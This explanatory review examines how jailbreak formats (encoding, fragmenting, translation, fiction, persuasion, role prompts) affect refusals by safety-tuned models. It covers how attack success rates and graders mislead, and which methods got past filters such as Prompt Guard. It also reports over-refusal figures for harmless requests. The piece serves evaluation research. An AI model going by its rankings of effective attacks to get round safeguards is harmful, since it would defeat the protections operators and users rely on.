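# How the wording and format of a request affect whether safety-tuned language models refuse it

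## Direct requests, indirect formats and refusal

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers safety-tune the models behind chat assistants, which means giving them extra training to decline certain requests, such as those for instructions for making a weapon or help with a fraud. This training works well when someone makes a harmful request in plain words, but less reliably when the same request is made in code, in fragments, in another language or inside a story.

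A direct request is a harmful request in plain words, with nothing added to disguise or justify it. An indirect format rewords or repackages the request but keeps its aim. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safety training should have prevented. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark design from the industry consortium MLCommons, instead defines a jailbreak by its intent, so it counts failed attempts as jailbreaks too.

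### How a model comes to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the training data for one recent model included public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The pretraining objective does not single out harmful requests for refusal. Developers can train the model to refuse them in post-training, or leave that step out. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of its model, without safeguards, in some of its tests.

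The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets it out, developers collect *N* pairs of a prompt *x* and a desired response *y*, and adjust the model to make this average loss as small as possible:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} -\log P_\theta\big(\text{token } t \text{ of } y_i \,\big|\, x_i \text{ and the earlier tokens of } y_i\big)$$

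Here *P* is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to the next token of the desired response, so the loss is high when the model gives that response a low probability. Some training pairs match an ordinary instruction with a helpful answer, and others match a harmful prompt with a refusal. The formula is the same for both kinds, so the model learns to imitate refusals the same way it learns to imitate helpful answers. The paper cites Bianchi and colleagues (2023) for the finding that a mix with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. But the loss only covers prompts in the training set, so whether the model also refuses a harmful prompt that looks nothing like them depends on how it generalizes.

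The wording of refusals in the training data also matters. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split these refusals into a boilerplate statement ("I can't help with that") and a rationale. They found that training on the boilerplate makes models rely on superficial cues, so a model may refuse "Where can I shoot a good photo?" because of the word "shoot". Training on the rationales alone reduced these false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. Kim and Kim studied harmless questions that look harmful, but relying on superficial cues would presumably also lead models to misjudge harmful questions that look harmless.

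Many developers then train on preferences. People, or another model, compare two responses to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the preferred one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this through a separate reward model that scores responses, while direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* lists feedback from humans and AI among the model's training techniques.

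In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained refusal into three open models of eight or nine billion parameters in three ways: with plain examples, with examples that included a chain of reasoning for the safety decision, and with a preference method called ORPO. The method as well as the data changed how the models computed refusal internally. No method achieved all three of the researchers' goals, which were refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behavior that small edits can correct. Two safety-tuned models may therefore react quite differently to the same rewording.

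Safety-tuned models also learn to refuse questions that they lack the knowledge to answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) separates these refusals from safety refusals by training the two kinds into the same models one after the other. Training safety refusals first gave high rates of safety refusal but substantially reduced general capability and factual correctness. The reverse order preserved capability and correctness and still produced both kinds of refusal. An evaluator who sends a scrambled request needs to distinguish the two kinds, because "I don't know" is not evidence that a safeguard worked.

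### Refusals and blocks

The model itself produces a refusal, while a block comes from something around the model, usually an external classifier, which is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes such guardrails as layers around the core model and gives Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service as examples.

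Anthropic's recent releases illustrate the separation. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. Mythos may therefore answer a question that is blocked in Fable.

A blocked request may still get an answer from another model. When Anthropic launched the first such pair in June 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics. The company said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* adds that Fable 5 can also refuse a flagged prompt outright, and that users see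 a message when the weaker model takes over. After an outright refusal, the user may have no way to tell which layer stopped the request.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation, also affects how a model responds to harmful requests. Anthropic ran its harmful-request tests on Fable 5.1 with the extra production safeguards off, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of responses were harmless, compared with 99.53% with a near-final version of the consumer site's system prompt. The prompt thus made harmful responses about eleven times rarer, while refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34%. Anthropic grades this test conservatively, so many of the responses counted as harmful without the prompt discouraged the harmful act but gave too much procedural detail. Even so, a refusal rate for Fable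 5.1 is hard to interpret unless the evaluator specifies the configuration.

### Three families of indirect format

Take a harmless question, "How do I bake bread?", to stand in for a direct request. Indirect formats fall into three families.

A **reversible transformation** encodes the request so that the reader can recover the original text exactly. For example, the bread question written backwards begins "?daerb". A short program could undo the change without using the meaning of the words.

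A **partial reconstruction** gives the request in pieces or with gaps, so the model has to work out the full question before answering it. The user might supply "how do I bake" and "bread" separately and ask the model to join them, or leave out the last word and describe it as what a baker sells by the loaf.

A **reframing** keeps the request in readable language but changes the story, role, justification or style around it. For example, a user who wants to know how to make a loaf of bread might ask for a scene in a novel where a baker teaches an apprentice to make one, or say they are a student who needs the method for a dissertation on grain.

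Translation falls between reversible transformation and reframing. "Comment faire du pain ?" resembles an encoding in that nearly every word changes while the content stays the same. But translating it back may not restore the original wording, since a translator could just as well write "How do you make bread?", and millions of people read French without decoding anything. How a model handles a translated request depends on how much of that language was in its training data, which is not a property of the format. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported tests of plainly harmful requests in seven languages. The harmless response rate ranged from 99.11% in English to 99.87% in Arabic. Changing the language alone made little difference in these tests, but all seven are major languages, and the tests didn't cover languages with little written text.

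Other researchers mostly classify translation as encoding. *JailMeter* (2026), a framework for judging jailbreak responses, groups encoding, translating and disguising in one "implicit" class. Maple and colleagues exclude multilingual prompts from their scope, although they list translation among the major families that a taxonomy should cover.

Their taxonomy has four families, and a rule that every prompt must fall into exactly one category. Giarrusso and colleagues have seven, which they drew from earlier taxonomies and from 1,364 conversations in which 48 participants, from a master's course, attacked a small Italian-English model. The nearest matches are these:

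| Format | Giarrusso and colleagues | Maple and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible transformation | Encoding and obfuscation | Encoding abuse |
| Translation | Encoding and obfuscation | Out of scope |
| Partial reconstruction | Cognitive overload (decomposition) | Composition and ordering (recombining fragments) |
| Reframing | Impersonation and fiction; persuasion; privilege escalation | Overt carriers; perturbation (paraphrase); composition and ordering (benign framing) |

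The mismatches affect how to interpret results. Maple and colleagues' composition family includes both recombining fragments and using an innocent scenario, so a score for that family cannot show which technique produced the result. They also use "direct jailbreak" for prompts that tell a model to ignore its rules or adopt an unrestricted persona. These prompts are reframings rather than direct requests, because they add a command or a role to the request.

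Some formats could fit more than one category. Giarrusso and colleagues class vowel removal as obfuscation, along with misspelling, but it fits better with partial reconstruction because a reader needs context to tell whether "brd" means bread, bird or beard. People also combine formats, such as by putting an encoded phrase inside a story. Giarrusso and colleagues annotated their conversations to capture these combinations, whereas Maple and colleagues set aside prompts in which no single mechanism dominates.

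### Two senses of difficulty

Papers on jailbreaks often describe one format as more difficult than another, which can mean either harder to refuse or harder to understand. Notation from *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) helps to distinguish the two meanings. An attack *J* turns a harmful question *q* into a prompt *p* = *J*(*q*), and a model *M* returns a response *r* = *M*(*p*). For a direct request, *p* is *q*. A format is hard to refuse if the safeguard does not react to *p* as it would to *q*, and hard to understand if the model cannot work out *q* from *p*.

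Refusals can fall whether or not the model understands the reformatted request, but a format poses much danger only if it is both hard to refuse and still intelligible to the model. Suppose a user writes "brd" for "bread", and the model reads it as "beard" and gives advice on shaving. The model has not refused, but its answer does not help with baking. Early studies, as Mu recounts, would have counted this answer as a success because they counted any response that did not open with a stock refusal phrase.

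*TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, handles this with three labels instead of two: refused, jailbroken, and deflected, which covers irrelevant, incomplete or evasive responses. Under this scheme, the shaving advice doesn't count as a successful jailbreak. The deflected label doesn't show why the model failed to answer, though, because an evasive response may be a soft refusal and an irrelevant one may be a misunderstanding.

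Anthropic found that its plain single-turn tests had become "saturated", with recent models scoring near the maximum. It therefore generated new harmful requests and made them less explicit "to increase their difficulty", meaning to make them harder to refuse. There were 5,000 for each of 14 policy areas, all in English. Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to 99.18% of them, compared with 99.11% of the plain requests in English. Three earlier models scored 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points lower on the new set. The comparison is rough, since the plain set was handwritten and included a category on explosives that the new set lacked. Still, the results give no evidence that vaguer wording alone made much difference to those models.

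The same exercise had a bigger effect on harmless requests. When Anthropic added elaborate justifications and academic framing to them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50%, up from 0.04% on the plain English set. Anthropic attributes the increase to Sonnet 4.5's tendency to treat a long, detailed preamble as a possible attempt to make a request look falsely legitimate. Opus 4.6's refusal rate fell from 0.37% to 0.04%.

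### Why evaluators compare formats

A test made only of direct requests can overstate how safe a model is, because anyone determined to get a harmful answer can reword the request. A model that responds to a request's purpose and one that responds to alarming words may both refuse 99 direct requests in 100, and the difference shows only when the wording changes.

Maple and colleagues distinguish safety evaluation, which uses ordinary prompts, from jailbreak evaluation, which measures how far safety degrades under attack. They recommend a paired design, in which evaluators run a set of seed prompts on a system, run transformed versions of the same prompts on the same system, and compare the results. The difference was called the resilience gap in an earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark. Pairing matters because two sets of unrelated prompts may differ in subject and severity as well as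 format. Judging the responses remains a problem even with pairing. Maple and colleagues published their method without comparative scores because they had not yet established how reliable their automated graders were on each type of attack.

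## What a success rate measures

Papers on jailbreaks usually sum up a test in one number, the attack success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common formula for it. A test has *n* harmful requests, and the model gives up to *K* responses to each. A grader *J*, which can be a person, a rule or another model, checks each response *y* against the original request *q* and returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. Then

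$$\text{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for at least one } t \le K\,\big]$$

The term after the sum is 1 if any response to request *i* succeeds, so the rate is the share of requests that get at least one successful response. With *K* = 100, a model that refuses a request 99 times and answers it once scores the same on that request as a model that answers it every time.

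*K* is the attempt budget. A paired comparison of an indirect format *F* with direct requests has to keep the budget, the grader and the model's settings the same, as well as the requests:

$$\text{gap}(F) = \text{ASR}_{J,K}(F) - \text{ASR}_{J,K}(\text{direct})$$

Published comparisons often change the budget or the grader along with the format, which makes the difference in success rates hard to interpret.

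### How the attempt budget raises the rate

Suppose that every response to a request has the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. All *K* responses fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so

$$P(\text{success within } K) = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

Nguyen and colleagues work through an example in which each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*p* = 0.01). With 90 attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.99^90, or about 0.40, so the chance of at least one success is about 60%. With 400 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 98%. The model is equally likely to refuse each attempt whether there are 1, 90 or 400 of them.

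In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a well-known comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. One attack, which varied the model's generation settings, had a success rate of 89%, while an older attack had a rate of 31%. But the 89% came from the best of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% came from a single response. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. The researchers liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

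The formula holds for a single request, and an evaluator can't safely apply it to an average over many. Imagine one test in which all 100 requests have a 1% chance per attempt, and another in which ten requests have a 10% chance and the other ninety have none. Both have an expected success rate of 1% with one attempt. With 90 attempts the first reaches about 60%, while the second can't pass 10%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for such differences by treating the chance of success as a quantity that varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If its parameters are *a* and *b*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts becomes

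$$1 - \frac{B(a,\, b+N)}{B(a,\, b)}$$

where *B* is the beta function. To fit *a* and *b*, an evaluator needs several attempts at each request, because single attempts reveal only the average.

Differences between requests can strongly affect how often repeated attempts succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled two Llama 2 models at many temperatures, which set how random the choice of each token is. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough to make at least one success likely in 49 attempts.

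### What counts as a success

The simplest grader is keyword matching, an early method that counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It is consistent and takes little compute, but it ignores the quality of the answer.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a grader to measure how much a response would help someone with a harmful aim. The StrongREJECT grader is a set of written instructions for a language model, which reads the original request and the response and makes three judgments. It decides whether the response is a refusal (0 or 1), and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

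$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

If someone asks how to bake bread and the model replies "Gather your ingredients, combine them, and apply heat until done," a grader might rate the reply 2 for specific and 3 for convincing. Those ratings rescale to 0.25 and 0.5, which average to a score of 0.375. Keyword matching would count the same reply as a full success. Under the grading instructions, a response with no relevant content also counts as a refusal, so advice on shaving would score zero.

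Souly and colleagues chose the two ratings from ten candidates because these two best predicted the researchers' own scores in a small trial. The rejected candidates included "harmful", "articulate" and "comprehensive". The researchers weighted the two ratings equally for simplicity.

The grader was validated on responses from four models to 60 requests, put in 17 different ways. Few of the jailbreaks worked on the three safety-tuned models, so the fourth model, which had no safety tuning, supplied enough harmful answers for the test. Five hired labelers scored 1,361 responses, and the median of their scores served as the reference.

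Keyword matching overestimated success by 0.484 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Four graders that used a prompted language model overestimated it by 0.152 to 0.354, while OpenAI's moderation service, which flags harmful text, underestimated it by 0.161. StrongREJECT was off by 0.012 and a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark by 0.013. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, keyword matching's ranking of the methods had a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking, so the methods it ranked highest tended to be ones that people ranked low. The correlation for StrongREJECT was 0.846.

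Part of this advantage comes from the definition of success. The same researchers instructed both the labelers and the grader to judge how useful a response would be to a malicious user. Moderation services are built for a different purpose, which explains part of their "bias". StrongREJECT was also less accurate on the responses that matter most, with an average error of 0.196 on those to which people gave at least some credit, compared with 0.077 overall. Still, its scores stayed close to the human scores for all 17 methods, which is important for comparing formats.

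The project began with a surprising result in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023), which reported a 43% success rate for harmful requests translated into Scots Gaelic. The rate was based on human labels for whether a response engaged with the request, and the paper illustrated it with the opening of one alarming answer about explosives. Souly and colleagues put the same question to the same version of GPT-4 and sampled three answers. *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024) recounts that one answer started much like the published one, so the replication at first looked like a success. But the rest of that answer was vague and of little or no use, as were the other two answers.

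This re-test covered only one request and three responses, so it can't show what the success rate over all 520 requests should have been, but it does show how much the definition of success matters. All three answers engaged with the question, so they would probably have counted as successes under the original labels, but they would score poorly on usefulness. The 43% could be an accurate count of answers that stay on topic and still be a poor measure of how many would help anyone. Souly and colleagues then scored 37 methods with their grader and tested whether jailbreaks themselves make a model's answers worse.

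### Eight methods and three graders

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of grader matters across several kinds of attack. They took 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, and tried eight attack methods on three small open models: Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. They also sent each request once in its direct form.

The researchers graded the results in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counted a request as a success if any candidate response contained none of the listed refusal phrases. The second used a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. When a method produced several candidates, a separate scoring model picked the one to classify. For the third, the researchers gave StrongREJECT's instructions to the model Qwen3-30B and counted a request as a success if its highest-scoring candidate scored above 0.5.

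The table averages the results over the three models, so each percentage is a share of 150 cases.

| Method | Candidates graded per request | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Refinement by a second model | 3 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 5 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
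| Layered fiction | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Computed suffix | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Evolved prompt | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Example dialogues | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Direct request | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation into low-resource languages (those with little text to train on) ranked first of the eight methods by keyword matching and last by the Qwen3 grader. The success rate for translated requests was 83 percentage points higher than for direct requests by keyword matching, but 5 points lower by the Qwen3 grader, even though translation had four chances per request and the direct request had one.

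The content of the responses accounts for much of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final Vicuna responses that the scoring model had picked and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. For example, a model asked "How do I bake bread?" in Scots Gaelic might reply "How to bake bread", which contains no refusal phrase but doesn't answer the question. Vicuna seems to have treated the request as a translation task. Phrase matching may also have missed some refusals, since a refusal may no longer match a stock English phrase after machine translation.

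These 31 responses also cast doubt on the trained classifier. It counted 40 of Vicuna's 50 translated requests as successes and 10 as failures, so at least 21 of the successes were translations of the request.

The three graders can't be ranked from lenient to strict, because the order changes with the type of request. The classifier scored translation far higher than the Qwen3 grader did, but it counted none of the 150 layered-fiction cases as a success, while the Qwen3 grader counted 56. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the two may define success differently or differ in how they handle stories and multilingual text.

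Nobody had checked the Qwen3-30B grader against human labels in this setting, and Souly and colleagues' validation used another model. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive prompts, which came first by its own grading, and guided the refinement method. It may give higher scores to prompts or answers of the kinds it helped produce, although refinement came only sixth of the eight methods.

Fifty requests is also a small sample. By the calculation Souly and colleagues use for their 313 requests, a rate near 50% is accurate to within about 5 percentage points at 90% confidence. For 50 requests, the margin is about 12 points. Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment only once and don't claim that their differences are statistically significant. A swing from 96.0% to 2.7% is far too large to be sampling noise, but the order of the methods in the middle of the table could easily change. None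 of the eight methods was a reversible transformation or a partial reconstruction, so the study can't show how graders handle encoded or split requests.

### Changing the budget

In a follow-up on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues changed how many attempts two methods got per request and graded the results with Qwen3. Under the original settings, layered fiction got one response per request and scored 32%, while rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and scored 64%. When the researchers allowed layered fiction five responses and cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds, layered fiction took the lead, with 66% to rewriting's 16%.

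The smaller budget alone may not explain why rewriting's success rate fell, because the change removed starting points as well as responses, and each round builds on the one before. Rewriting also calls the model to revise and check its prompts, so two methods with five responses each may use very different amounts of computation.

The layered-fiction result also illustrates the warning about averages. If every request had a 32% chance of success per attempt, about 85% of requests (1 − 0.68^5) would succeed at least once in five attempts. The observed 66% fits better with some requests succeeding easily and others hardly ever.

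In another experiment, the researchers sent each of the 50 direct requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, their software's default. In the main test, with one response per request, the model's success rate on these requests was zero by all three graders. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the trained classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 grader. The keyword result means only that every request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase, and some of the responses the researchers inspected were incoherent text containing words from the request.

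The 50% figure is more worrying. If every request had the same chance of success per attempt, a 50% success rate within 100 attempts would imply a chance of about 0.7% per attempt. A test that asked each of the 50 requests once would then find no harmful answer about 70% of the time, making the model look safe. The real chances surely differ between requests, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the rate over 100 attempts isn't an estimate of the chance per attempt.

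Grading errors build up over repeated attempts, just as successes do. If a grader wrongly passes a share *f* of failed responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *K* failed attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an error rate of 1% would produce a false success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts. By the same arithmetic, an error rate of 0.7% could produce the 50% result even if none of the answers were harmful.

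The best evidence against that reading is a manual check that found at least one successful response for about 42% of the requests. One author judged success informally, but those judgments largely matched the Qwen3 grader's on the cases the grader had passed. Nguyen and colleagues therefore think it likely, though not established, that safety training makes harmful answers to these requests rare but still possible.

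Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 2 7B with 160 requests from an earlier study. They sampled 50 responses to each unchanged request at a very high temperature of 2.0, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The earlier study had reported 31% for direct requests with one response each, and 88% for its best jailbreak with about 50 responses each. The graders weren't identical, but repeated sampling may account for much of the jailbreak's apparent effect. Many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful, so the 83% is not the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests about political activities.

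When comparing formats, evaluators should give the direct request the same number of attempts, so if a format gets five, the direct request should also be sent five times. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this alongside a single-attempt baseline. They also suggest plotting the success rate against the number of attempts instead of reporting it for only one number of attempts.

### How often graders are wrong

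A matched budget doesn't remove the effect of grading errors. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the grader passes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. With one response per request, the rate that an evaluator should expect to report is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. On one system the grader passes 90% of real successes and 30% of failures, so the reported rate is 60%. On the other it passes 76% of successes and 16% of failures, so the reported rate is 46%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the grader. The same can happen with two formats on one model, because a story, a garbled reply and a translated answer may each mislead a grader in a different way. Chouldechova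 and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators report a grader's accuracy separately for each model and method.

Mu compared six graders on two sets of responses that people had already labelled. One set has 400 responses, including refusals. The other has 330 and leaves out refusals, so it concentrates on the harder cases. Five of the graders need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that differences between them would come from their methods. The sixth grader, HarmBench, used its own classifier.

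JADES, a grader that breaks the request into smaller questions and scores the response on each, was the most accurate on both sets, at 92.3% and 95.2%. StrongREJECT followed with 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench came third. The larger set was made by the same team as JADES, which might have favored JADES there, but it also ranked first on the other set. The graders that use one overall verdict did worse, which suggests that breaking the judgment into parts helps.

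On the harder set, a grader can have high accuracy and still be wrong about many of the responses it counts as successes, because people had labelled only 73 of the 330 that way. The grader from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, was right 85.5% of the time there. Mu's figures imply that it counted 85 responses as successes, of which 30 (more than a third) were failures, and that it missed 18 real successes. These errors partly cancelled out, so the success rate it produced, 26%, was close to the human figure of 22%.

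Even JADES graded 3.9% of the failed responses in this set as successes. If its errors were independent, 50 such responses to one request would include at least one false success about 86% of the time. An ordinary test would produce fewer false successes, since most failed responses are plain refusals, which a good grader rarely misjudges. But a format that turns refusals into confused or evasive answers makes more of the responses hard to grade.

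*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models under five kinds of test, from direct requests to automated attacks, and found that four graders, including HarmBench, performed only slightly better than chance on average. Its sample was very different from Mu's, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. It labelled only responses that a version of the StrongREJECT grader had already judged harmful, which removed nearly all the easy refusals. The result shows that graders are poor at telling real successes from false ones among responses that already look harmful, but not that they perform at chance on all responses.

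Those hard cases have a large effect when an attack draws many responses and needs only one to pass. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a method that samples many slightly altered copies of a request had the highest reported success rate. After the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its passed responses that people also judged harmful, this method had the lowest. They recommend collecting several passed responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

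Using several graders doesn't solve the problem either, because for some kinds of request the graders in this study agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) replaces the single open-ended verdict with simpler tasks that any off-the-shelf language model can do. Its method is designed to avoid false successes, even if it misses some real jailbreaks. The tests used only small models as graders and targets. Such a grader may suit an evaluator who wants to confirm that a jailbreak works, but it could falsely reassure one who wants to show that a model is safe.

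Human labelers follow different standards in different studies. StrongREJECT's labelers took off credit for factual errors, while those for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would fail. The same incorrect answer could therefore count as a failure in one study and a success in the other. Usefulness is a sensible standard for instructions, but harassment can do harm without being informative.

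When graders disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. For translation, reading the responses showed that keyword matching had counted many failures as successes, but this doesn't confirm the Qwen3 grader's figure of 2.7%. For layered fiction, the classifier counted 0 successes in 150 and the Qwen3 grader counted 56, and Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels to check either count against.

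## Benchmarks that test many formats on the same requests

Four studies from 2024 to 2026 each tested many formats on one set of requests with one grader, which removes some of the differences that make separate papers hard to compare. All four ranked readable reframings at or near the top and encodings in the lower half, but their results for splitting differ sharply. Most also gave some formats far more attempts than others.

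### Thirty-seven methods in 2024

After validating their grader, Souly and colleagues used it to compare 37 jailbreak methods on 313 requests and three models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. They dropped any request that any of nine popular models readily answered, and kept only those for which a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. The three target models refused the remaining requests by default. The results are average answer-quality scores from 0 to 1, not attack success rates.

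More than a dozen of the methods encoded, translated or split the request. Most of the others kept it readable and added a role, a justification or rules about the form of the answer. Most methods scored low, and only 11 of the 37 reached 0.20 on GPT-4o.

The strongest methods had a second model rewrite the request in readable language. One approach keeps revising the request until the target gives a useful answer. The other, which Souly and colleagues tested in five versions, turns the request into a persuasive argument. Bowen and colleagues report that the best of the remaining methods averaged only 0.37 on GPT-4o, so the four methods that scored higher, from 0.39 to 0.74, must all have been rewriting methods. Bowen and colleagues named encoding and translation as examples of "empty" jailbreaks that deserve less research effort.

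Some scores depended heavily on the model. One method averaged 0.70 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.23 on GPT-4o and 0.05 on Llama 3.1. Computed suffixes, which are strings of text found by an optimization program and added to a request, worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on the two newer models. Souly and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the newer models to resist these suffixes.

The researchers also took the highest score that any method achieved on each request. These scores averaged 0.95 on GPT-4o, 0.99 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.96 on Llama 3.1, well above the best single method. At least one method therefore worked on nearly every request, even though most methods failed on most requests.

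However, choosing the best of 37 methods means making at least 37 attempts, which would probably raise the score even if they all used the same format. More attempts also make it more likely that a grading error raises the score, and the grader was instructed to give the higher score when unsure. The result is good evidence that a determined attacker with many methods could get answers from these models, but weaker evidence that the variety of formats, rather than the number of attempts, was responsible.

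### How filters change the order

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 jailbreak methods on nine models, using 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories taken from five companies' usage policies. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Vicuna 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4 Turbo graded each response on three aspects, and its grades matched human labels more closely than those of earlier graders.

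The direct requests succeeded 42% of the time overall. The rate was about 85% in six categories, including political activities and unauthorized professional practice, and about 15% in the other ten. Souly and colleagues had removed requests about politics and unlawful practice from their own set for this reason. Chouldechova and colleagues used the same 160 requests in the repeated-sampling test described earlier.

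Averaged over all methods and models, the indirect formats raised the success rate in the ten stricter categories from about 15% to 46%, but lowered it in the six permissive ones from about 85% to 67%. An overall average mixes these two effects. For example, the plain encoding had an overall success rate of 16%, compared with 42% for direct requests, but much of that drop could come from models failing to read questions they would have answered in plain English.

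The researchers then tested the models with eight defenses, first one at a time and then all together. The defenses included a reminder in the system prompt, several external classifiers, and a filter for text to which a language model assigns low probability. One of the classifiers was Prompt Guard, a small Meta model for detecting jailbreak prompts. The table gives success rates averaged across the models.

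| Method | No added defense | Prompt Guard only | All eight defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search from a handwritten prompt | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Refinement by a second model (two methods) | 64–65% | 56–59% | 16–19% |
| Splitting, with milder synonyms | 63% | 57% | 36% |
| Handwritten role prompts (three) | 43–62% | 0% | 0% |
| Translation into Zulu | 30% | 29% | 4% |
| Encoding with added instructions | 28% | 28% | 6% |
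| Encoding alone | 16% | 16% | 2% |

The method with the highest success rate was also one of the easiest to stop. It starts from a fixed handwritten prompt and searches for additions that make it work, so its prompts all resemble one another. Chu and colleagues found the same for every method that builds on a handwritten prompt. The methods that were hardest to stop write a new prompt for each request, so a filter has less to recognize. With all eight defenses on, splitting moved from fifth place to first.

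Prompt Guard may have caught every handwritten prompt partly because it had seen similar ones in training, since the role prompts came from a popular public website. A newly written role prompt might be more likely to get past it. The comparison also measured only how many attacks got through and how many succeeded, not how many harmless requests the eight defenses would block. This omission matters most for translation, where nearly all of the drop from 30% to 4% came from the filter for improbable text, which would presumably also flag a harmless question in Zulu.

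Results for encoding varied widely around the average. Encoded requests succeeded 49% of the time on both GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, but at most 15% on the other seven models. Chu and colleagues think the more capable models did worse because they could read the encoding. Weaker models may have looked safe only because they couldn't read it.

### A second ranking, with newer models

The Security Cube benchmark compares attacks by their success, cost, consistency and transfer between models. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it in *SoK* to test 13 attack methods on ten models with requests from HarmBench. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B (2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B (2025). A yes-or-no grader decided whether each response fulfilled the original request.

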